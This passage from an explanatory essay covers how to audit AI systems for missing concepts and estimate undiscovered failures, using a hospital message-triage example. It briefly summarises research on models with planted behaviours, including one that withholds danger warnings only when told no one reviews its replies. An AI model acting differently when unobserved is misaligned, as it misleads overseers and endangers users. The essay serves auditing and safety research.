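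The success rates in the table come from the Llama models, which Kane and colleagues did not screen. Sheshadri and colleagues had shown that each of these models displayed its behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, which is a weaker standard than the screening. If only seven in 13 of the hardest Llama models had a behaviour strong enough to observe, and all the successes came from those, the 22% success rate on that group would correspond to about 41% on behaviours the auditor could have found. There is some evidence against this assumption, because flattery and self-promotion failed the screening in Qwen, but the auditor reliably identified both in the Llama models with chat alone. However, flattery is easy to guess when the auditor is allowed ten guesses. The comparisons between tools are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, because every tool was tested on the same targets,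 but anyone who uses the Qwen models to score an audit should screen them first.

Kane and colleagues screened the models to prepare a test of their own method, which trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how readily the model learns it. All seven models that passed the screening learned a related behaviour more readily than ordinary Qwen did. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but needs to suspect it and supply examples of it.

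### Planting a presence is different from creating an absence

A model with a planted behaviour does something that an ordinary model doesn't. The auditor has to find an input x for which

f<sub>planted</sub>(x) ≠ f<sub>ordinary</sub>(x)

and notice that the answer is odd. A category gap shows only when someone compares two inputs, and neither answer need look odd. "Your appointment has been cancelled" is a perfectly normal reply, and it becomes a mistake only when someone knows that the message reported a death.

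Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant faults changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults arose naturally. If a model never learned a concept, auditors have no feature to find and no training documents to recover. The tools that did best in AuditBench could therefore be useless for finding missing concepts, and some that did badly might be useful.

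One of the behaviours that Kane and colleagues planted in a different set of models comes a little closer. The model answers practical questions without mentioning a danger that the user has described, but only when its instructions indicate that nobody reviews its replies. Ten attempts to make the model reveal this behaviour gave much the same results as with a control model that always warned. The model does warn users when it is told that its replies are reviewed, so it has the concept of danger, but the category is idle, in the sense used here, when its instructions indicate that there is no review.

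### An experiment that hid 124 terms

In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the right category is missing from a written list. In their benchmark, agents read papers about fruit fly genes and describe each gene with terms from the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of about 48,000 terms for what genes do. Experts had already assigned the correct terms. In one experiment, the researchers hid rare, specific terms, which removed the right answer for 124 of 770 gene-term pairs. The agent, which ran on GPT-5-mini, could not find or use a hidden term, but it could either choose another one or describe the missing concept in its own words.

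When the correct term was hidden, the agent mostly chose a nearby one, such as "heart development" instead of "adult heart development". The scoring gave partial credit for related terms, so the agent scored 48.4% on the hidden terms and 55.4% on the available ones. That drop is small given that the right answer was unavailable in every hidden case, and someone who saw only the overall score could easily miss it. The hospital's accuracy figure has the same weakness.

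The agent wrote only 49 descriptions of its own for all 100 genes. Another language model matched 44 of them to some term in the full ontology, and six exactly matched a hidden term. The average similarity to the hidden terms was 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match.

This experiment does test whether an agent can find a missing concept, but the concept is missing from a list. GPT-5-mini may well have learned about adult heart development during training, so the result doesn't show how well an auditor would do with a model that lacks a concept. The result is more relevant to someone who asks a language model to find omissions in a reference list. The partial credit may also have encouraged the agent to settle for a nearby term. Newer models might do better.

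### Whether language models notice deletions

The audits described so far rely heavily on language models, so it matters whether these models notice when something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, then asking for the missing parts. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score was F1, which combines the share of missing parts that a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

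The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored an average of 71.2% on finding deletions, and no model scored above 40% on code. When the researchers added lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Deletions were also harder to find when there were fewer of them, which suggests that a single omission would be especially hard to find.

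Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another, because a model can attend to an added line but not to one that has been deleted. When they put the words "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look.

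All 14 models are now old, and a simple program that compares two files could do the task perfectly. Semantic omissions are harder to detect because there is no complete version to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied them in clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and asked language models to judge each note against the transcript. The eight judging methods scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

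Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking each one against the note improved detection. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes didn't produce usable detection. The improvement depends on having a transcript, but an auditor looking for missing concepts has only the reference list, which may be incomplete too.

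Finding omissions in the list itself seems to be harder still. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes tests in which language models reviewed sets of acceptable answers. When two members were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, although they added about one wrong member to each complete set. GPT-5.1 at first seemed much better, mainly because it was more willing to add members. An auditor who asks a language model what is missing from a list should therefore also give it some complete lists, to see how many omissions it wrongly reports.

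### Models with knowledge removed

A model that truly lacks a concept would make a better test case. One way to make such a model is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used unlearned models to check a method that tells whether a model is hiding an answer or doesn't have it. The method adapts a police technique in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones.

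For each option in a multiple-choice question, Dingeto records the activations at the option's last token. Questions that the model is known to answer correctly provide a direction for recognition:

w = average of (x<sub>correct</sub> − mean of x<sub>wrong</sub>)

In a new question, the option whose activations x point furthest in the direction w counts as the one the model recognises. With eight models instructed to give wrong answers, this method picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After unlearning, recognition of the removed material fell to about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

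This is the closest published test to what an audit for missing concepts needs, because the method detected a known absence. But the examiner supplied both the questions and the possible answers, so the method, like a probe, can only confirm a gap the examiner already suspects. Unlearned knowledge may also be suppressed rather than gone, since Dingeto cites several studies in which a little further training restored much of it.

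Models trained from scratch on text from before a certain date don't have that problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compares it with models whose training text stops at 1930, 1900, 1899 and 1875. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for classical Chinese up to 1840. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Other families have a new cutoff every year, so that economists can test forecasts with a model whose training text predates the outcome.

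Researchers usually check such a cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts later text. TypewriterLM predicts text from after its cutoff less well, requiring 30% more bits per byte. This increase alone doesn't identify missing concepts, because style and vocabulary change too, and Llama 3.1 8B shows a 42% increase across its own 2023 cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* uses a more specific test, based on long annals compiled after 1840 whose entries can be sorted by the year they describe.

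No published study appears to have used any of these models to score an audit for missing concepts. They would also be too easy a test of whether an audit can find a single missing concept in an otherwise ordinary model. A model whose training text ends in 1913 lacks thousands of concepts, and an auditor could find one immediately by asking about antibiotics.

### How to score an audit for missing concepts

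A suitable experiment would remove one concept at a time:

1. One team chooses several concepts, some common and some rare, and tells nobody outside the team.
2. For each concept, the team trains one model on the full data and another on the same data without any examples of the concept, replacing them with other text. It repeats this from several random starts, because two training runs can differ by chance.
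3. The team confirms the gap with pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. The full model should distinguish them, and the filtered model should not, either in its answers or in its activations.
4. Auditors receive some filtered models and some full ones, without being told which is which. They know the task but not the concepts, and return a short ranked list of missing distinctions, each with a pair of inputs to demonstrate it.
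5. The team counts how often the removed concept is on the list, and how often auditors report it for a full model. It also tests the other reported gaps, since some may be real even though nobody created them.

The hospital could run a small version of this experiment cheaply by deleting every message about side effects from the training data, retraining its network and asking an outside team what the new network fails to distinguish. If the team tried both a sparse autoencoder and a comparison with the nurses' protocol, the hospital would learn which was more likely to reveal this kind of gap. A large language model would have to be trained from scratch many times for the same experiment, though TypewriterLM shows that this is feasible at a moderate size.

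Removing the concept is likely to be the hardest step. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact was still there in some form. Removing a concept from billions of words would be much harder. A filter that deletes "side effect" and "rash" would miss "these tablets don't agree with me", and the network might still learn the concept from such messages.

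The auditors in this experiment would also have an advantage they lack in practice, because they would know the concept even if they didn't think of it. Researchers could avoid this by using models with historical cutoffs. If both the auditor and the target were trained only on text up to 1913, both would lack concepts that arose later. Researchers could then give the auditor text from 1946 and see whether any method alerted it to a concept from that year. Today's period models are small, and some can only continue a text, so they would make poor auditors for now.

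## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know whether the auditors missed it, but in an ordinary audit nobody knows how many failures remain. Examiners can learn something about the failures they haven't seen by counting how many times they have seen each of the others. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species a survey missed, and software testers have borrowed their methods.

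### Failure types seen only once

Suppose examiners read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot and note which type of failure, if any, each one contains. Some types appear many times, and 24 appear exactly once.

To estimate the chance that the next conversation will show a new type, the examiners can set aside one conversation and check whether its type appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, that conversation would have been a discovery. After doing this for all 1,000, they will have found 24 such conversations, one for each type seen once. The estimated chance is therefore 24/1,000, or 2.4%. In general it is

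f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. This is the Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen. Conversations without a failure count as one very common type. If a conversation can contain several failures, the formula estimates the average number of new types per conversation instead.

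The same missing mass can come from a few missing types or from many. A figure of 2.4% could mean 24 unseen types that each occur in one conversation in 1,000, or 2,400 that each occur in one in 100,000. A few thousand more conversations would reveal most of the 24, but if there were 2,400, new types would keep appearing for a very long time.

### How far off the estimate can be

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, combine earlier results into a guarantee. If M is the true missing mass, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

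|M − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/δ)/n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 conversations, the right-hand side is 0.161, or about 16 percentage points, so the true chance of a new type could be anywhere from 0 to about 18.5%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take roughly 257,000 conversations.

This worst-case bound holds however common or rare the types are, as long as the conversations are independent draws from the same source. It is loose because the proof adds the largest likely error in the estimate, the largest likely variation in the missing mass, and a gap of up to 1/n between their averages.

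The error is usually much smaller. If the rare types turn up independently, another sample of 1,000 conversations would typically contain between 14 and 34 types that appear exactly once, which would put the estimate between 1.4% and 3.4%. An examiner could reasonably report that range as a rough guide.

Neither range covers conversations unlike those in the sample. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) point out in *NOVA* that when a model generates the observations, the Good-Turing estimate describes only what the current generator has not yet produced in that batch. If a language model writes the test prompts and starts to repeat itself, fewer types will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though real users may still run into failures that none of those prompts would trigger.

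### Estimates in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on many automatically generated inputs. Each path that an input takes through the software counts as a species. In one example, a fuzzer spent a week testing a library that reads JPEG images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
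| Paths taken by exactly one input (f₁) | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by exactly two inputs (f₂) | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row comes from a formula called Chao1, which estimates the number of unseen types as

[(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂)

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and the formula gave an estimate of about 1,430 still undiscovered, for a total of roughly 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the second estimate was too low and the first was probably much too high.

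One likely reason is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that produced new behavior, so its inputs are not independent. This also made one of Böhme's forecasts of how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach too low. Ten minutes into the test, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within a percentage point, and across six programs the estimates improved as testing continued.

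Such estimates are hard to check on large programs because nobody knows the true total. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, therefore plan to test twelve estimators on artificial programs built to have a known total.

The fuzzer never crashed the JPEG library. Böhme treats the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability, but only for vulnerabilities that the checking tool can detect and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The tool in this example detected memory errors, so it would not have flagged a picture decoded in the wrong colours.

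### Two teams and their overlap

A second method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. A 2015 security column from USENIX, a computing association, explains it with frogs in a pond. Biologists catch some frogs, mark them, release them and later catch some more. The share of marked frogs in the second catch indicates what share of the pond's frogs the biologists caught the first time.

Suppose one team of examiners finds 30 failures and another finds 25, with 15 in common. The first team found 15 of the second team's 25, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, its 30 imply a total of 50:

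N = n₁n₂/m = (30 × 25)/15 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures each team found, and m is the number both teams found. Together the teams found 40 different failures, which leaves 10 unfound.

Numbers this small make the estimate quite uncertain. A corrected version, Chapman's formula, gives (31 × 26)/16 − 1, or about 49. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives the standard error for this formula, which is about 5.3 for the two teams, so a 95% interval runs from 39 to 60. Since the teams have already found 40, anything from none to about 20 could remain.

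This interval assumes that the teams work independently. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each team finds a given failure, and p₁₂ is the probability that both do, the formula gives on average about

N × p₁p₂/p₁₂

If the teams find failures independently, p₁₂ equals p₁p₂ and the estimate is about right. If both tend to find the same failures, p₁₂ is larger than p₁p₂ and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 failures, but 50 of them occur only in Spanish messages and neither team reads Spanish. Of the other 50, one team could find 30 and the other 25, with 15 in common. The formula would then estimate 50 failures in total. Since the teams found 40 distinct failures between them, the estimate would imply that 10 remain, when 60 do.

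Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Dividing the work between the teams does this by reducing the overlap in what they find. False alarms also raise the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If 5 of the failures that only the second team reported were false alarms, the correct estimate of the total would be (30 × 20)/15 = 40. The teams would have found 35 genuine failures, leaving an estimated 5 unfound.

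Language models are cheap to run many times as examiners, but different models can miss the same things. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), older open models typically found only three or four vulnerabilities in a file that contained nine. If several models stop after finding the same few conspicuous vulnerabilities, the large overlap in their findings will wrongly suggest that little remains undiscovered.

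Running one model repeatedly isn't enough to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security software, ran Claude five times on the same code and counted the problems it reported beyond those on the company's own list. Of 161 such reports, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. An estimate based on these runs would cover what Claude might eventually report, including false alarms, but not the problems it never detects.

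### Uses on AI systems

The best-known use of Good-Turing on language models concerns facts rather than types of failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the number of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many are missing from it. They apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions.

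Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, come closer to the purpose of an audit. They divide the situations a system will meet into states and ask how much of its work falls in states with too few examples:

B(τ) = Σ p(x) over all states x with fewer than τ examples

p(x) is the probability of state x in use. With τ = 1, this quantity is the missing mass. With τ = 5, its reported value is about 95% both for data from wearable motion sensors and for the main diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

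These figures depend heavily on how finely the states are divided. In one public collection of movement data, Pal and colleagues counted 14 states using only the person's activity, 44 after adding the tilt of the sensor, and 78 after also adding the intensity of movement. Merging states can only lower the result, so a coarse list makes a system look better covered. The reported figures also use observed frequencies in place of p(x), which gives a state with no examples a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the existing examples are spread and includes no estimate for states that never appeared.

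Other uses address narrower questions:

- *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) refines Good-Turing for cases with only a few answers from a language model. Chao1-style formulas overshoot there when the question is how many new meanings a few more answers would bring.
- Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the chance of outputs as rare as one in a billion, but someone has to specify the output first.
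- Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites work that applies capture-recapture to security audits by language models and to label errors. In the second case, the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

No published study appears to have estimated how many concepts a model lacks.

### An omission that model and examiner share

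There is a general argument that no estimate of this kind can account for certain omissions:

1. Good-Turing and capture-recapture use only counts of recorded failure types.
2. To record a new type, an examiner has to recognise that a case is a failure and that it differs from the types already recorded.
3. Examiners recognise failures using their own categories.
4. Therefore, if the model and all its examiners lack the same distinction, the resulting failures add nothing to the count of types, however often they occur.

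The first premise follows from the formulas. Good-Turing needs only f₁ and n, and capture-recapture needs only n₁, n₂ and m.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared human reviewers with a language model that judged conversations with a coffee company's ordering assistant. The model could file problems under three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The reviewers confirmed 30 recurring patterns of failure, and 15 of these, such as losing track of the customer's cart, fitted none of the headings.

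The judge often flagged such problems anyway. In 220 test conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected faults, and 114 of them described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. It filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. In its record of failures, brand voice had 43 entries, intent 28 and personalisation 3. Treating these headings as failure types would have given a Good-Turing estimate of zero for the chance of a new type, because none of them appeared exactly once.

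This also exposes a weakness in the third premise. The judge could describe a lost cart even though it had no heading for one. People can also notice that something is wrong before they have a name for it. An examiner who reads that a patient's father has died will probably stop at that sentence, even if no list mentions notices of death. The premise is true only when nothing about the case seems wrong to the examiner, so the argument covers fewer omissions than it first seems to. Examiners therefore have a reason to keep free-text notes and count types from those instead of from fixed headings.

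For the omissions that remain, the records would be identical whether failures were absent or common, so no formula could tell the two apart. Theodoro cites the corresponding result in statistics, that nobody can determine the size of an unrecorded population without an assumption that the data cannot test. The Good-Turing estimate can even become more reassuring, because each unrecognised failure is counted as an ordinary conversation, which increases n but not f₁.

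A similar omission can occur when someone builds a test. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which measures how well AI systems review code, first used a language model to decide which known defects were detectable. The paper acknowledges that this filter may have removed defects that a person could catch. A system would lose no points for missing any such defects.

### Adding different examiners

One reply is to use examiners who are unlikely to share the model's omissions or each other's. Theodoro's experiments show how much this can matter in a simpler problem, estimating how many of an AI agent's actions no log recorded. The test system replayed recorded sessions and kept a complete count of the actions for comparison. Each run had about 330 actions, and an outage interrupted both activity logs at once.

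With only those two logs, capture-recapture gave a 95% interval that contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. On average, about 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate fell short by about 54, so it detected almost none of the missing actions. Theodoro then compared the logs with a record of what had changed by the end of the run. This record missed about 40% of actions, mostly ones that later actions had undone or overwritten. But it missed actions for a different reason than the logs did, and the interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. The analysis excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

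A different kind of record helps only if it shows the actions missing from the logs as often as it shows the rest. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the end record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals became barely wider, and an examiner could not have detected the problem from the result.

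Adding more lists doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them, but *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) notes that the usual models still assume no interaction among all the lists at once.

In an audit for missing concepts, different examiners can be people in different jobs or different kinds of tools. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), one Claude model found every listed vulnerability in ten of 17 classes and none in four. Snyk's own conventional scanner produced the list, so the comparison can't show which tool is better, but it does show that a scanner can cover whole classes that a language model misses.

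Adding examiners helps when at least one of them recognises the failure. For example, the hospital's bereavement office might spot the misfiled notices of death at once, and no estimate would be needed to reveal them. If none of the examiners recognises the failure, adding more like them makes the estimate look better supported but no more accurate.

### Injuries and other outcomes

Another reply is that people can notice the consequences of some failures without a special category. In Tempe, a woman's death was obvious before anyone knew how the software classified pedestrians. Outcomes can also show how much the known failure types leave unexplained. If 12 patients became seriously ill while waiting for an answer and known faults in the hospital's system account for 9 of those cases, the other 3 deserve investigation.

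But an outcome doesn't identify its cause. Tests that check only whether an order ended up correct avoid the judge's blind spots, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they can't show where the conversation went wrong. The hospital also might never connect a patient's illness with a message that the network misfiled two days earlier.

Records of even the most serious outcomes can be incomplete. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning* applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict because the available lists do not include everyone who died. Many failures also cause no physical injury, so injury records omit them. For example, offering a dead man a new appointment upsets his daughter, but no injury record will include it. Before deployment there are also few real outcomes to examine, and a simulation includes only the consequences its designers built in.

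### Unexpected prediction errors

The third reply is the most promising for an examination before deployment. If a system predicts something measurable, an examiner who doesn't know which concept is missing can still compare the prediction with what happened. The software in Tempe kept mispredicting the woman's path while its sensors recorded her actual positions. On a test track, even someone who had never thought about people crossing away from crosswalks could have measured that error in metres.

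The shared omission must not distort the quantity. The hospital staff's labels are therefore unsuitable, because they contain the same omission as the network.

Software that looks for unusual inputs can only partly substitute for such an estimate. Pal and colleagues point out that these methods score one case at a time and do not show how much of a system's work falls in poorly covered areas. They add that rare but valid cases can be a problem even when the data as a whole has not changed. A detector might well pass the message "My father died last week and will not need Thursday's visit" because it consists of common words and resembles an ordinary cancellation.

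The hospital could instead predict whether patients attend their appointments. The dead man won't attend his, and the hospital will record the absence even if nobody has thought of notices of death. But patients miss appointments for many reasons. If 10% of patients miss theirs, the total will typically vary by about 30 from one group of 10,000 to the next by chance alone, so five absences caused by deaths would not stand out. Slice discovery might group those five cases if their messages were similar enough, but someone would still have to read them.

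## What an examination before deployment would involve, and what developers do now

No standard tells an examiner in what order to use these methods. Based on their strengths and weaknesses, a sensible order would be:

1. State what the system decides and when each decision would be wrong.
2. Build the reference list with the people the system affects as well as its developers.
3. Look for missing entries with guide words from hazard analysis.
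4. Write down what happens to a case in every category, including "other".
5. Test separately whether the system recognises each distinction and whether it acts on it.
6. Search for failures without a hypothesis.
7. Estimate how much remains unfound.
8. Decide what the system does with cases that fit nothing.
9. Record what would trigger another examination.

The first four steps don't require a trained network, so the hospital could do them before it labelled a single message.

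### Decisions and the people they affect

The hospital should start with what its system does. The system uses a message's label to send it to a desk and set how long it can wait. If the label is for appointments, the system also sends an automatic reply. For each action, the examiners ask when it would do harm. Offering a new date is wrong if the patient has died, is already on a ward, or also mentions chest pain.

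This way of asking comes from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis (the structured search for ways a system could cause harm). Analysts list the actions a controller can take, work out when each would be unsafe, and trace how the controller might take it anyway. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument about controlling AI systems and concluded that it can find causes that less structured analysis may miss.

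To build the reference list, the hospital could ask triage nurses, pharmacists, interpreters, the bereavement office, receptionists, patients and relatives. They should write their lists separately and before they see the four labels, because the labels would influence what they think of. It probably helps to ask about cases instead of categories, such as the last message that a receptionist didn't know where to send. Relatives are essential because a survey of patients alone would miss notices of death.

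The lists will conflict. The bereavement office will want a separate category for deaths, while a manager may want to keep four queues. If the hospital records who asked for each distinction and what goes wrong without it, anyone who later drops one will at least know the consequences.

### Guide words

Another form of hazard analysis, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), began in the chemical industry in the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains how a HAZOP team divides a system into parts, lists the attributes of each part, and combines every attribute with short guide words such as "no", "more", "part of" and "other than". Each combination suggests a possible deviation from what the designers intended.

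*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes HAZOP as based on the assumption that deviations from design or operating intentions cause risk events. This is a problem for an audit of missing concepts, because the intention itself can omit a concept. When the network files a notice of death under appointments, it does what the hospital trained it to do. The team should therefore apply the guide words to the messages and the people who write them, as well as to the software.

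| Guide word | Applied to | Case it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | The patient | The patient has died |
| Other than | The sender | A relative or carer writes |
| As well as | The request | Chest pain appears at the end of a complaint about a bill |
| Part of | The content | The symptoms are in a photograph that the network can't read |
| Reverse | The request | The patient wants to stop a treatment |
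| More | The number of messages | A patient writes for the fifth time in two days |
| Late | The reading | An urgent message arrives on Friday evening |

A team that already knows about notices of death can easily fill in the first row. Another team might read "no patient" as a message sent to the wrong hospital and move on. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that success depends greatly on the analysts and that the number of combinations can explode. Eight guide words and ten attributes give 80 deviations to ask about, which a team could discuss in a few days, but those 80 form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three. A message about a bill in which a relative mentions a death already combines three deviations.

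### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), that treats unknown hazards as a separate problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, whether from poor performance or from an inadequate specification, such as the missing goal for pedestrians in Tempe. A preliminary version appeared in January 2019, ten months after that crash.

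The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), a scenario becomes known when the developer identifies its hazard, and safe once the developer has reduced that hazard. The developer also has to look for scenarios it hasn't thought of. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a pedestrian-braking component, explains that any unknown hazardous scenario found during validation is added to the known ones.

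Nobody can give an example from the unknown hazardous group, because a scenario is no longer unknown once someone names it. Developers can only try to shrink the group. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the aim is to make such situations as rare as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard offers no way to measure the group's size and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

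*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) questions the assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. The evidence on missing concepts also gives reason to doubt it. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

The standard doesn't apply to hospitals, but a hospital could borrow its practice of treating unknown scenarios separately. Before release, the hospital would then need both a good score on known types of message and evidence from a search for new types.

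### A consequence for every category

The hospital can lay out its labels as a reviewer could have laid out Uber's classes. Suppose the result looks like this:

| Category | What happens next | Longest wait before a person reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | An automatic reply offers a date | No limit |
| Prescriptions | The message goes to the pharmacy desk | One working day |
| Billing | The message goes to the accounts office | Five working days |
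| Clinical questions | The message joins the nurses' queue | Two working days |
| None of these | (empty) | (empty) |

The last row is empty because the network must choose one of the four labels. Appointments, which sounds like the least risky category, is the only one where a message may never reach a person.

A second table should cover the 12 possible moves from one label to another. Suppose a pharmacist receives the message about a rash, waits a day and passes it to the nurses. If the queue software restarts the clock, the patient could wait three working days instead of two, even though neither the network nor the nurses made a mistake.

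### Testing recognition and use

For each distinction on the list, the examiners need closely matched pairs of messages, a probe for the network's activations, and a record of where each message goes. If the activations differ but the messages still go to the same queue, changing the rules around the network may be enough. If the activations don't differ, the network probably needs new examples and retraining.

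The hospital probably won't have time to test every distinction this way, so it could begin with those where a mistake causes the longest wait or the most harm. If 100 notices of death all reach a person, the failure rate for similar notices is probably below 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Real notices are better for this test than ones written by staff, for the same reason that the interpreters' Spanish messages were a poor substitute for the patients' own.

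### Reading messages at random

Slice discovery and replay are useful for searching without a hypothesis, but the hospital may do best to start by having people read messages without seeing the network's labels. The readers would note in their own words what each message needs, then compare their notes with what the system did.

If one message in two thousand reports a death, a random sample of about 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample at 30 seconds per message would take 50 hours. A hospital that receives 4,000 messages a day would receive 6,000 in a day and a half. For a case ten times rarer, the same search would take 500 hours, so reading alone soon becomes impractical.

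The notes also contain the counts needed to estimate the missing mass. A simpler check is to read a second sample. If the readers find no new types of failure in 6,000 fresh messages, they can be 95% confident that all the types missing from the first sample together make up less than one message in 2,000. This limit applies only to failures the readers can recognise, in messages like last year's. The hospital should report the figure along with who read the messages and which kinds of message the sample lacked.

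### Messages that fit nothing

A network can pass a message to a person when its confidence is low, but this wouldn't catch a notice of death that it files under appointments with 99% confidence. The hospital could add a fifth label, "none of these", and train it on the misfits that the readers found. The label would work better on similar messages than on kinds that nobody has seen.

The hospital therefore also needs to limit the damage when the network is confidently wrong. The measures listed in ISO 21448 include restricting a function and handing over authority. Here, the system could offer a date only when a message asks about dates and nothing else, and hand all other messages to staff. It could also send a plain acknowledgement instead of an offer, since a bereaved daughter would probably not mind being told that the hospital has received her message.

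Random checks can find what remains. If appointments make up 1,500 of the 4,000 daily messages, a person who reviews one in 50 of them before the automatic reply goes out would do 30 reviews a day. With an average of two notices of death a day, the reviewer would see one about every 25 days. The hospital might well prefer a higher rate for the first few weeks.

Someone also needs to be responsible for reviewing requests marked "none of these" by a set deadline. Otherwise the category becomes like Uber's "other", which held things the system didn't understand and did very little about. The hospital should also track the size of the category, because staff may stop reading it carefully if it fills with ordinary requests.

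### When to examine the system again

The examiners should write down the software version, the reference list, the people consulted and the messages sampled. A later reader can then tell which conclusions still apply. Several events should trigger another examination:

- a new version of the network or the queue software, since the school-bus failure at Waymo appeared only after an update;
- a new use, such as letting the system answer medical questions;
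- a new group of patients, or a change in what patients write about;
- a complaint that fits no known type of failure;
- a rise in messages that staff move to another queue or that fit no category.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement of this kind in its analysis of AI models. If a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards were designed for, the surrounding system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The hospital's equivalent would be to switch off automatic replies until someone has examined the change. ISO 21448 also extends into the operation phase.

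### What system cards report

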